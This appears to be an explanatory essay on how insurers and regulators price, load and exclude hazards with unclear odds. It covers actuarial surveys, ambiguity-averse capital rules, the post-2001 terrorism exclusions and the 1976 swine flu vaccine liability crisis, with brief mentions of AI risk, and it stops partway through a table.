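# How insurers and regulators handle hazards they cannot quantify, and what this means for advanced AI

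## What does an insurer need to know to price a risk?

An insurance buyer pays a small, certain sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay a larger one if a specified loss occurs. Insurers mostly rely on records of past losses. They have paid for so many house fires and car crashes that they can estimate quite closely what next year's will cost. They have few or no records for other hazards, such as a new kind of terrorist attack, a reactor accident, a pandemic, a cyberattack that hits thousands of firms at once, or a serious failure of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. Businesses want cover against these hazards too, and regulators still have to decide how much money an insurer should hold for them.

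### The parts of a premium

Kunreuther (1998), in *Paying the Price*, gives an example of 100,000 wood-frame houses in California that suffer $20 million of fire damage in one year, an average of $200 a house. If the next year is similar, $200 is the expected loss on each policy, meaning the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept and at what price, then adjust this figure for each house's value, its distance from a hydrant, and the quality of the local fire department.

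An insurer that charged exactly $200 would fail, since it has staff to pay and some years are worse than average. Whatever it adds on top is the loading. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, break an adequate premium into four parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + a charge for fluctuation + a charge for doubt about the estimate

The charge for fluctuation is mostly the cost of capital. To survive a bad year an insurer needs money beyond its premiums, and the investors who supply that money want a return on it. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, start from a 1990 model by the actuary Rodney Kreps, in which the price P of a new contract is

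P = L + Rσ, where R ≈ [yz / (1 + y)] × (ρ + σ / 2σ_b)

Here L is the expected loss including administrative costs, and σ is the standard deviation of the contract's result, or how far it typically falls from the average. R depends on y, the yearly return that investors require, and on z, which grows as the insurer insists on a smaller chance of ruin. It also depends on ρ, the correlation between the contract and the insurer's existing business, and on the size of σ relative to σ_b, the standard deviation for the whole book. For a small contract unrelated to the insurer's other business, ρ is zero and σ / 2σ_b is tiny, so the charge almost vanishes. The same contract costs far more if it tends to lose money in the same years as the rest of the book.

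Several other parties affect the price. Brokers represent the buyer, usually a company, and arrange its cover. Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers. In one of Kunreuther's examples, the insurer pays the first $50 million of losses from a single disaster, the reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and the insurer pays anything above $100 million. Credit-rating agencies grade an insurer's ability to pay its claims, and fear of a downgrade can lead managers to hold extra capital. Solvency regulators set the minimum capital an insurer must hold by law, called solvency capital. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough to keep its chance of ruin within a year to no more than one in 200.

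### Ten thousand policies

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of producing a $1 million claim. Expected claims are 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $100 million a year, whether or not the claims are correlated. If the claims are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), just under 10, so the yearly total has a standard deviation of about $10 million. In almost every year, the total falls between $70 million and $130 million. If instead a single cause triggers either every claim or none, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

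These two books have the same expected loss but need very different amounts of capital. To survive all but one year in 200, the insurer with independent policies needs about $126 million, which is $26 million more than its expected claims. The insurer with the common cause needs the whole $10 billion, because that cause occurs more often than once in 200 years. If investors want a 10% annual return, capital adds roughly $260 to the $10,000 expected loss on each independent policy and about $99,000 to the same expected loss on each policy in the other book. Few buyers would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

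The result also depends on the 1% being right. If the true chance of the common cause were 0.4%, the one-in-200 test by itself would require no capital against it. Whether experts put the chance at 0.4% or 1% would therefore change the capital required by $10 billion.

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event will cause claims on many policies. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984), written from the reinsurer Swiss Re, notes the apparent paradox that an insurance company usually grows more stable as it takes on more uncertainty. This happens when the risks are independent, because good and bad luck on separate policies cancel out. When they are not independent, growth only increases the size of a disaster. House fires are usually independent, but a fire that spreads through a city causes many claims at once. The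 New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business.

Insurers usually guard against many claims at once by capping how much they cover in any one place, say $250 million in a given earthquake zone. This works when the claims share a cause that is tied to a place, but software failures often aren't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so customers in unrelated trades and countries could all claim at once.

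### What the buyer knows, and what the buyer does

The odds of a claim also depend on who buys the policy. Suppose half the population has a 10% chance of losing $100, the other half has a 30% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. A $20 premium matches the average expected loss, but it is a bargain for the riskier half and poor value for the rest. If only the riskier half buys, a problem known as adverse selection, the insurer loses an average of $10 per policy.

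Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Kunreuther reuses the same figures to show the difference. A buyer has a 10% chance of loss before buying insurance but becomes careless afterwards, which raises the chance to 30%. An insurer that charged $10 based on the old records then loses $20 on average. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the buyer, through a deductible (the buyer pays the first part of the loss) or coinsurance (the buyer pays a share of it). *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the theory of why moral hazard leads to contracts that cover less than the full loss.

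Insurers can also inspect what they insure. In 1865 Boston Manufacturers, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), offered to renew one mill's policy at the old rate if the mill added a force pump and at a higher rate if it did not. To make that offer, the insurer needed some idea of how a pump changes the odds of a large fire.

### Four states of knowledge

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. An insurer can easily group house fires, for example, but has no such group for the launch of an unprecedented product.

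Later decision theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, thought this distinction could be eliminated. People will bet on unique events, and the odds they accept reveal their personal probabilities. If their bets follow a few reasonable-looking axioms, every uncertainty can be assigned a probability and treated as a risk.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, answered with an urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Asked whether they would rather win $100 on red or on black, people very often choose red. Asked whether they would rather win it on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", the same people choose "black or yellow". The preference for red implies

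P(red) > P(black)

while the preference for "black or yellow" implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

No set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer the bet whose odds they know. Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came from answers to hypothetical questions. Some eminent respondents kept to the axioms, but others, including Savage himself, violated them and stood by their choices after reflection.

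Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what bothered these people, which was uncertainty about the probability itself. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the evidence, so it can be high even when data are plentiful, if experts interpret them in conflicting ways. Surveys have since found that underwriters also dislike ambiguity and quote higher premiums when the odds are unclear.

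A strict follower of Savage would call that a bias, but insurers also have an arithmetical reason to care about uncertainty in a probability. If two equally credible models put the yearly chance of a claim on each of the 10,000 independent policies at 0.5% and 1.5%, the average is still 1% and expected claims are still $100 million. But actual claims will now cluster around either $50 million or $150 million, depending on which model is right, and the standard deviation rises from about $10 million to about $51 million. Selling more policies does not help, because an error in the probability affects all of them at once, as a common cause of loss would. The last term in Biener and Eling's premium covers this risk.

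Knight's line and Ellsberg's urn leave room for finer distinctions, and four states of knowledge are worth keeping apart.

*Known odds.* The records are long and the experts agree. Fire in ordinary houses comes close, and a roulette wheel comes closer.

A risk is *ambiguous* when people can list the possible outcomes but dispute their probabilities. Walker and Dietz give the example of hurricane damage in the southeastern United States, where data on the most intense storms are limited, there are competing models of hurricane formation, and climate change may be altering the pattern.

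Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or even the list of possible outcomes. Loss of human control over a highly capable AI system is an example, because specialists differ on how likely it is, how it would come about and what damage would follow.

Knight also allowed for hazards nobody has thought of, which he described as occurrences too revolutionary and unexpected to count as errors of judgment. When manufacturers took up chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody foresaw damage to the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the mechanism in 1974. An insurer covering a refrigerator maker in 1935 could not have charged for that hazard or excluded it by name.

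The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and a hazard can move from one to another. Ozone damage went from unimagined to disputed after a single publication. Earthquakes have moved part of the way from ambiguity towards known odds as seismologists and engineers have built computer models of them, but the 1994 Northridge earthquake still did considerably more damage than predicted for an earthquake of its size.

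### When is a risk insurable?

Kunreuther says an insurer must be able to do two things: estimate how likely an event is and how much it would cost, and set a premium for each class of customer. Even then, the insurer may still find no buyers at a profitable price. Berliner proposed a longer list in a 1982 book, *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, and the industry still uses it. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), for example, applies it to generative AI. The nine criteria below follow Biener and Eling's version. The right-hand column describes what happens to each one when nobody has a usable probability.

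| Criterion | Requirement | Without a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses are independent and predictable | Fails |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive it | Can hold, if the insurer limits what it sells |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Holds only if people know the size of a loss without knowing its chance |
| Loss exposure | A large pool of policies | Can hold, though the pool may share one cause |
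| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive | Hard to check |
| Premium | Covers costs and is affordable | Fails: no basis for the expected loss |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyer and insurer | Under strain, as insurers offer less |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Unaffected |
| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover | Unaffected |

Berliner's original wording of the fourth criterion was stricter. It called for frequent losses, and a hazard with no record fails that outright.

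The failures of randomness and premium matter most because they remove the first term of the price, on which every later term depends. The information problem is less clear-cut. Adverse selection arises only when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, so shared ignorance does not cause it. With a new technology, however, the buyer usually knows more, because it may have built the technology.

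An insurer can know its maximum possible loss even when it cannot estimate the probability of a claim. If it sells ten policies, each with a policy limit of $1 million (the most it will pay), its claims cannot exceed $10 million. Small limits can therefore get a market started before any data exist, but they do little for a buyer whose loss might run to billions.

An insurer that faces a hazard it cannot quantify has three main responses. It can sell the cover and add a further loading for what it does not know. It can write an exclusion, a clause that removes a named cause or type of loss from the policy. Or it can plan around scenarios without estimating their probability, working out what a specified disaster would cost and whether it could pay the claims.

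## How much more do insurers charge when the odds are unclear?

Market prices rarely show how much extra insurers charge when the odds are disputed, because policies hardly ever differ only in how well the insurer knew the odds. Researchers have therefore mostly asked insurance professionals to price hypothetical risks. Some professionals read that everyone agrees on the chance of a loss, while others see the same number but read that experts disagree about it.

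### Actuaries and a computer warranty

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked actuaries and other economically trained people to price insurance, both as sellers and as buyers. When a loss was unlikely, both sides named higher prices if its odds were ambiguous. The effect faded as the loss became more likely, and buyers facing a very probable loss preferred ambiguity. Sellers disliked ambiguity more than buyers did. Some rare hazards may therefore go uninsured because the seller wants a bigger mark-up than the buyer will pay.

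Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) ran a larger survey for *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*. They wrote to 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 42% sent usable answers. The actuaries advised an imaginary computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that costs $100 to repair. The chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the company expected to sell either 10,000 or 100,000 machines. The parts either failed independently or shared a manufacturing flaw, so that if one failed they all did. In half the versions, experts had tested the part and agreed on the chance of failure. In the other half, the same number was the actuary's best estimate, but the experts disagreed and the actuary was told not to feel at all confident in it.

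When failures were independent and the odds were agreed, the expected loss made up 85% of the price on average. When the odds were disputed, it made up 56%, which implies a price about 1.5 times as high. With a common flaw, disputed odds lowered the share from 60% to 36%, which implies a price about 1.7 times as high. The mark-up was generally larger for rarer failures.

Some groups of actuaries raised their prices much more than these averages suggest. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives medians for the version with 100,000 machines, a common flaw and a 1% chance of failure, where the expected loss is $1 a machine. The median actuary wanted about $1.22 a machine when the experts agreed and about $11, the fair price for an 11% chance of failure, when they disagreed. This ninefold increase may be unreliable, because each group had 14 to 22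 actuaries and the averages for the same version imply a ratio of only about three. Another six actuaries refused to insure at any price, and five of them had the version with a common flaw and disputed odds.

The actuaries charged more for a common flaw when experts disagreed about its probability, which is hard to reconcile with standard theory. If a flaw breaks every machine or none, the insurer faces a single bet, and only its average estimate of the probability should matter. An insurer that maximises expected utility, however cautious, would charge the same whether the experts all say 1% or give different estimates that average 1%. Independent failures are different because doubt about the probability makes their total less predictable, as with the 10,000 independent policies earlier. With a common flaw, either all the policies pay out or none do, so the disagreement doesn't widen the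 spread of outcomes.

Their notes give some idea why. Seventy of them wrote down their reasoning, and all began with the expected loss. Twenty stopped there, 30 named a higher price without explaining it, 15 multiplied by an explicit factor and five added something for the standard deviation. One actuary, pricing a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss, asked for the expected loss of $35,000 when the odds were firm. When the odds were disputed, the same actuary multiplied that by 1.25, labelled the multiplier a "conf factor", and asked for $43,750. Another wanted a "20% hedge". Hogarth and Kunreuther found little guidance in the reading for the profession's exams on how large such factors should be.

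### Underwriters and reinsurers

Actuaries recommend prices, but underwriters decide them. Kunreuther and colleagues sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and received 171 replies from 43 companies. *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues, 1995) later gave a fuller account of the survey. Each underwriter priced an unnamed peril and either earthquake damage to a factory or a leak from an underground tank of toxic chemicals. For a 1% chance of a tank leak costing $1 million, the expected loss was $10,000. The average quote was equivalent to $17,500 when experts agreed on both the chance and the cost, $27,000 when they disagreed about the chance, and $32,300 when the cost was uncertain as well.

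The researchers also wrote to 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters, but only 123 gave valid answers. The table shows each group's prices as multiples of what it quoted when the chance and cost of a loss were both known. These multiples are based on the average cover offered per dollar of premium.

| Who quoted | Hazard | Chance of loss | Disputed chance | Disputed chance, uncertain cost |
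|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | Warranty, independent failures | 0.1% to 10% | 1.5 | Not asked |
| Actuaries | Warranty, common flaw | 0.1% to 10% | 1.7 | Not asked |
| Underwriters | Unnamed peril | 1% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Underwriters | Earthquake | 1% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Underwriters | Leaking tank | 1% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Reinsurers | Unnamed peril | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Reinsurers | Earthquake | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
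| Reinsurers | Defective product | 0.5% | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Earthquakes have the smallest ratios in both groups, even though they are poorly understood. The likely reason is that respondents did not believe the odds of an earthquake could be known. Both groups charged more for the earthquake with known odds than for the unnamed peril with the same stated chance, so that price probably already included some of the extra charge for unclear odds.

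The reinsurers' figures are the weakest in the table. Only 9% of reinsurers answered, and because the researchers had promised anonymity, they could not check how the other 91% differed. For the unnamed peril with known odds, the reinsurers' average answer even implied a price below the expected loss.

In follow-up interviews, reinsurers said they would probably still write a policy if experts disagreed about the odds or if the risk was unfamiliar, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price when they suspected that someone was withholding an important fact, or when they could not tell how good the information was. Kunreuther and colleagues connect those refusals with adverse selection. A ratio of quoted prices leaves out anyone who refuses to quote, so it understates how much ambiguity restricts cover.

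The loadings can also compound. An actuary who adds 25% may pass the figure to an underwriter who does not know this and adds another 50%, making the buyer's price about 1.9 times the original. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments. The surveys don't show how often this double counting happens, because each person answered alone. A response to the 1993 study, *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, stresses how much a manager's organisation and institutional setting affect the risks that manager takes.

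### An agreed range or two rival figures

Experts can leave an insurer unsure by agreeing only on a range for the chance of a loss, or by each giving an exact but conflicting figure. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether insurers treat these differently. Eighty people from US insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries, imagined a company that covers 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with a $100,000 claim for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms advised the company on the yearly chance of such damage. Either both firms said 1%, or both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

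The average price for a year's cover was $1,281 with the agreed figure, $1,596 with the agreed range and $1,668 with the rival figures. Insurers therefore charged 25% more with a range and 30% more with rival figures, though the gap between those two was not statistically significant. They charged about 9% more with rival figures than with a range for floods and 14% more for hurricanes, but neither difference was significant. For fires they charged 8% less with rival figures, a difference that just passed the usual test of significance.

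The respondents' opinions of the modellers only partly fit this pattern. When the two firms agreed on an exact chance of fire, everyone thought both were competent. When the firms contradicted each other, only 60% did, yet insurers given these contradictory estimates charged less than those given a range. For hurricanes, 52% of respondents found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact figure. As with the earthquakes in the earlier surveys, insurers may not believe that the odds are known, even when a questionnaire states that they are.

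Plain averaging might explain much of the 25% to 30% mark-up. The researchers chose 1% as the agreed figure because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2% (the square root of their product). An insurer that takes the ordinary average instead gets 1.25%, and so an expected loss of $1,250. The mean price for the agreed range, $1,596, is 1.28 times $1,250, and the mean price for known odds, $1,281, is also 1.28 times its expected loss of $1,000. If insurers averaged this way, their mean prices included no extra loading for the agreed range. (The paper includes a correction for this, but mistakenly uses $1,125 instead of $1,250.) Averaging explains less of the difference in median prices, which were $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for the conflict, both above $1,250, while the median for known odds was exactly the expected loss. The surveys from the 1990s mostly avoid this problem because they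 gave the same best estimate in both versions.

### From a limit on ruin to a price

Several of the actuaries in the warranty survey complained that nobody had told them how much the company could afford to lose. Walker and Dietz start from that question. Their insurer wants the highest expected profit it can get, subject to a limit θ on its probability of ruin. It therefore holds the smallest amount of capital, Z, that meets the limit:

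Z = the smallest x for which P(losses > x) ≤ θ

A new contract raises the capital the insurer needs from Z_old to Z_new. If investors require a yearly return y on the extra money, the contract has to earn that return on top of its expected loss L:

premium = L + y × (Z_new − Z_old)

So far the insurer has one probability of ruin. Now suppose that several models give different ones. The insurer takes the highest and the lowest, P_max and P_min, and combines them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

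Z = the smallest x for which α × P_max(losses > x) + (1 − α) × P_min(losses > x) ≤ θ

The weight α reflects the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. The insurer uses only the most pessimistic model at α = 1 and only the most optimistic at α = 0. If the models are spread evenly around a central one, an insurer with α above 0.5 holds more capital against an ambiguous set of policies than against an otherwise similar set with known odds. L is still an average across the models, so an insurer that dislikes ambiguity charges extra for it only because it holds more capital.

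In a simple example, an insurer sells one policy that pays $100 million if a catastrophe happens. The yearly chance of that is 1 in 1,000 under one model and 1 in 100 under another. The insurer thinks the first model is nine times as likely to be right, so its average estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%, and the expected loss is $190,000 a year. The insurer must keep its yearly chance of ruin to at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, and its investors want a 10% yearly return. The example leaves out expenses and the insurer's other business.

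| Situation | Ruin probability used | Capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models say 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | None | $100,000 |
| Both models say 1 in 100 | 1% | $100 million | $11 million |
| Models disagree, insurer averages them | 0.19% | None | $190,000 |
| Models disagree, α = 0.25 | 0.325% | None | $190,000 |
| Models disagree, α = 1 | 1% | $100 million | $10.19 million |

The $10 million gap between the insurer that averages and the one with α = 1 is the loading for ambiguity, since both have the same evidence and the same expected loss. An insurer needs capital for the policy once 0.1% + 0.9% × α reaches 0.5%, which happens at α = 4/9. Just above that point, it charges 54 times the expected loss.

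The jump is so large because the policy pays all or nothing. A weakness of the rule is that the capital does not depend on how credible each model is. If the insurer gave the pessimistic model a 1% chance of being right, it would still hold $100 million at α = 1. Somebody must also decide which models to include.

Hurricanes cause losses of every size, so they give smoother results. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) applied the rule to about five million Florida homes, using 15 models of hurricane activity and the same 1-in-200 limit and 10% cost of capital. The yearly premium for the whole portfolio ranged from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion, depending on which model an insurer trusted. With all 15 models and an expected loss of $3.8 billion, the premium was $11.3 billion at α = 0.5 and 20% higher, at $13.6 billion, under full aversion to ambiguity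 (α = 1).

Uncertainty about the odds added 43% to the premium for a portfolio of 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The six models disagreed about how well the buildings would withstand wind, and one predicted far more damage than the others. The premium was already five times the expected loss at α = 0.5.

Many insurers use the simpler method of blending competing models into one. They average either the probabilities that the models give for a loss of a certain size, or the losses that the models give for a certain probability. With the models weighted equally, both kinds of averaging produced lower premiums than α = 0.5 in both places. An insurer that averaged probabilities would have had to raise its premium by 15% in Florida and 30% in Dominica to match the α = 0.5 premium. Without Florida's most pessimistic model, an outlier, one of the two kinds of averaging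 gave a premium just above the α = 0.5 premium, so the result depends on the set of models. Even so, an insurer's software may remove a loading for ambiguity that its own actuaries would have added if asked directly. Dietz and Niehörster also note that nobody had yet measured α for real insurers.

### What actual premiums show

Dietz and Niehörster compare their Florida results with an estimate from the market for insurance-linked securities, through which investors take on catastrophe risk. The typical price of cover against US wind damage in that market was 3.3 times the expected loss, averaged over good and bad years. This falls between their multiples of about 3 at α = 0.5 and 3.5 at α = 1. They warn against reading much into the match, because their calculation ignores everything else on an insurer's books.

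Kubitza (2017), in *Do consumers benefit from more informed firms?*, estimated loadings from prices across the US property and casualty market. Loadings were large in lines with few observations, such as earthquake insurance, and in lines where losses depend on human behaviour, such as fidelity insurance (which covers theft by employees) and surety (which guarantees that a contractor will finish a job). They tended to be small in lines with a high volume of premiums, such as cover for damage to private cars.

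We would expect this pattern if insurers charge for ambiguity, but the lines of insurance also differ in other ways. Earthquake cover would need a lot of capital even if everyone knew the odds exactly, because one earthquake can cause many claims at once. This is less of a problem for employee theft, since a theft at one firm does not usually cause a theft at another.

Occasionally an outside source supplies the odds. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe a large European television maker that promised Belgian customers their money back if Belgium won the 1986 football World Cup. Bookmakers were offering 25 to 1, which implies a chance of about 1 in 26. The firm paid about $30,000 to insure a loss of $300,000, or about 2.6 times the expected loss. Bookmakers' odds include a margin that overstates the chance of winning, so the true multiple was probably higher. But the premium also had to cover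 the insurer's expenses on a one-off policy, and there is no comparable policy with known odds to show how much of the premium was for ambiguity.

Several US states set up funds to insure tank owners against leaks when private insurers showed little interest in doing so. One estimate put the funds' implied premiums at 10% of what a commercial insurer would charge. Either commercial insurers would have charged far more than their expected losses or the state funds charged too little, and we can't tell which from the prices alone.

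### Whether the loading survives competition

Competition gives insurers a good reason to charge for ambiguity. In a 1991 article, Jeryl Mumpower applied the winner's curse, a problem known from auctions, to insurance. Suppose a policy has a true expected loss of $10,000 and five insurers estimate it at $6,000, $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000, which is right on average. If each insurer charges its own estimate, the buyer takes the $6,000 quote and the winning insurer loses $4,000 on average. If the estimates are twice as spread out, from $2,000 to $18,000, the average loss is $8,000. An insurer that understands this adds a loading that grows with the disagreement, even if it does not dislike ambiguity.

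Kubitza describes a similar effect without rival bidders. Customers buy more cover when an insurer has underestimated the risk and less when it has overestimated it, so the insurer loses money even if its estimates are right on average.

Some of the loading in the surveys may therefore be a sensible habit carried over from real bidding. But the actuaries in the warranty survey also added a loading, even though that habit should not have mattered there, since they were advising a manufacturer on its own product and had no rival quotes to consider.

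Competition can also erode a loading. In a soft market, capital is plentiful and insurers cut prices to win business. Soft markets usually follow several years without large losses, but for a rare hazard those years are very weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the pessimistic model of the $100 million catastrophe is right, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. An insurer that began by giving that model a 10% probability should still give it 9.2% after ten such years, and its expected annual loss should fall only from $190,000 to about $183,000. A rival that ignored the model could have charged $100,000 a year throughout. It would very probably reach the tenth year with no claims and most of the customers, while an insurer asking $10.19 million would have sold nothing.

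The surveys cannot measure the effect of competition, because respondents don't risk losing customers to a cheaper quote. Walker and Dietz deliberately leave out competition, so their formula gives the price an insurer needs, which may be more than it can get. Hogarth and Kunreuther suggest that traders who get quick feedback learn to stop overcharging or undercharging for ambiguity. Feedback on rare catastrophes is slow, so pricing mistakes in either direction can last.

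Hurricane Andrew exposed one such mistake in 1992. Several insurers and reinsurers failed after it, mainly because they had based their prices and reserves on losses from the previous two decades. Those decades had been unusually quiet, with about 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year between 1971 and 1991, compared with 2.2 a year over the longer period from 1944. The insurers' data seemed to give them the odds, so they saw little ambiguity to charge for.

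Cover for an unclear hazard can be cheapest just before a disaster and most expensive just after it, because prices tend to rise after a large loss. Kunreuther and colleagues cite the economist Ralph Winter, who argued that big losses use up insurers' capital and that outside investors are slow to replace it because managers know more about the firm than investors do. Insurers then raise prices and cut cover, most of all for the hazards they find hardest to estimate. Satellite premiums, for instance, varied between 18% and 30% of a satellite's value from 1983 to 1986.

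## What happens when insurers exclude a hazard?

An insurer can exclude a hazard from the policy instead of guessing at a loading. This takes a few lines of contract wording and no estimate of probability. Somebody else then bears the loss.

### How the wording works

Whether a policy covers a new hazard depends on its wording. A named-peril policy pays only for losses from the causes it lists, such as fire and theft. An all-risks policy pays for any accidental loss unless it excludes the cause, so it covers hazards that nobody had in mind when drafting it. Insurers call this cover "silent" because the policy neither names nor excludes the hazard. They charge no separate premium for it and may not know how much of it they have sold.

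An insurer can also remove part of the cover. A sublimit caps what a policy pays for one cause of loss, below the overall policy limit. A write-back restores some of what an exclusion removed, usually for an extra premium. *Recent Developments in the Aviation Insurance Industry* (Hayes, Flouris and Walker, 2006) describes how airline insurers combined an exclusion with a write-back. One standard clause removed war, hijacking and other deliberate violence from every airline's policy, and another restored the airline's cover for claims by passengers and people on the ground. At first, insurers typically charged about 25% of the premium for this write-back. As competition grew, the charge fell to 10% and then often to nothing.

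Some exclusions apply only above a threshold. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, wrote a terrorism exclusion of this kind. *Terrorism Insurance* (Hillman, 2002), testimony from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes its terms. Insurers would pay claims as usual if an attack caused $25 million of damage or less in total, and nothing if it caused more. An owner with $1 million of damage would collect if the total came to $24 million and get nothing if it came to $26 million. Regulators accepted the threshold because 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial property and casualty cover in the United States, could each have become insolvent if they had to bear a $25 million loss alone.

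### Why primary insurers follow reinsurers

Suppose a primary insurer (one that sells directly to policyholders) covers a building for $100 million and passes $90 million of that to reinsurers. The reinsurers exclude terrorism on 1 January, but the building's policy runs until 30 September. For nine months the primary insurer could lose $100 million to an attack instead of $10 million, and it collects no extra premium. It can reduce its exposure only by excluding terrorism too at renewal.

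In early 2002, US insurers were still covering terrorism after reinsurers had begun to exclude it. Reinsurers could exclude it quickly because regulators do not approve reinsurance wording and most reinsurance contracts came up for renewal at the start of January. Primary insurers needed permission from most states, generally had to wait for each policy to expire, and had to give 30 to 60 days' notice. Hillman estimated that an insurer could go as long as a year without reinsurance for terrorism before it had changed all its policies. By 22 February, 45 states had approved the exclusion, mainly because they feared that insurers would fail. California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas had not, and they made up more than 35% of the commercial market.

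State laws also kept some terrorism cover in place. Nearly every state required workers' compensation insurance to pay for injuries at work whatever the cause. About 30 states required property policies to pay for fire whatever started it, and fire did much of the damage at the World Trade Center. So an insurer that excluded terrorism might still have had to pay a large part of the losses from a similar attack.

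### Swine flu vaccine in 1976

Insurers sometimes refuse to cover a hazard before it has cost them anything. In March 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population. Four drug companies were to make 200 million doses. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg describe what followed in *Liability*, a chapter of their 1978 study of the programme.

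The drug companies already feared lawsuits. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the manufacturer Wyeth to a baby who caught polio after being vaccinated. The court ruled that Wyeth had not adequately warned of the risk, though experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause this case.

Insurers worried less about awards like this than about the cost of handling claims. Their contracts obliged them to defend the drug companies in court, even against baseless suits. Nobody could estimate how many suits would follow when a president urged 200 million people to be vaccinated in an election year. Earlier polio campaigns were a poor guide because they were far smaller and took place when Americans sued less. In April Merck's insurer warned the company that cover was not feasible "at virtually any price". On 25 June the insurers' trade association told federal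 health officials that the manufacturers would have no liability cover for the vaccine after 30 June.

The manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine, which ended any hope of starting in July or August. Neustadt and Fineberg's next chapter, *Legislation*, recounts a congressional hearing at which Representative Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were using the threat of a pandemic to blackmail the public into paying higher rates. Under pressure, the insurers tried to form a pool. US companies would cover the first $12.5 million of each manufacturer's losses, for high fees, but nobody in the United States or abroad would cover the layer above that. On 30 July the insurers said again that they could not offer cover on any terms.

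Congress was reluctant to help until newspapers began reporting deaths from an unknown respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu was a possible cause for four days, until tests ruled it out. By then support for the bill had grown, and Ford signed it on 12 August. People injured by the vaccine would now bring claims against the federal government, which could recover money from a negligent manufacturer.

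Insurers returned once the government had taken over most of the liability. According to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979), they sold the manufacturers $220 million of cover for $8.7 million. The government treated the premium as a production cost and paid it.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Stapleton (1984) recounts in *Gaul v. United States* that officials stopped it in mid-December after finding a strong statistical link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 45 million people had received the vaccine. By the end of 1978, recipients or their families had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling $3.16 billion, and GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) later counted almost 4,000.

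These figures are the amounts claimants asked for, which are usually much more than they receive. By December 1978 the government had paid only 11 claims, totaling $36,600. Still, the insurers' fear of a flood of claims was reasonable. They had worried mostly about groundless suits, but the vaccine also turned out to have a real side effect.

### Terrorism after September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, US insurers considered terrorism so unlikely that they rarely mentioned it in commercial policies and charged nothing extra for it. The Joint Economic Committee's *Economic Perspectives on Terrorism Insurance* (2002) estimated that the attacks would cost insurers $40 billion to $50 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for the nine largest earlier insured terrorism losses since 1970 combined. Reinsurers, who were expected to pay about two-thirds of the cost, were the first to stop covering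 terrorism.

Buyers who wanted the cover back had to look for a separate policy. The table gives three examples from the Joint Economic Committee.

| Buyer | Old policy, terrorism included | New main policy | Separate terrorism policy |
|---|---|---|---|
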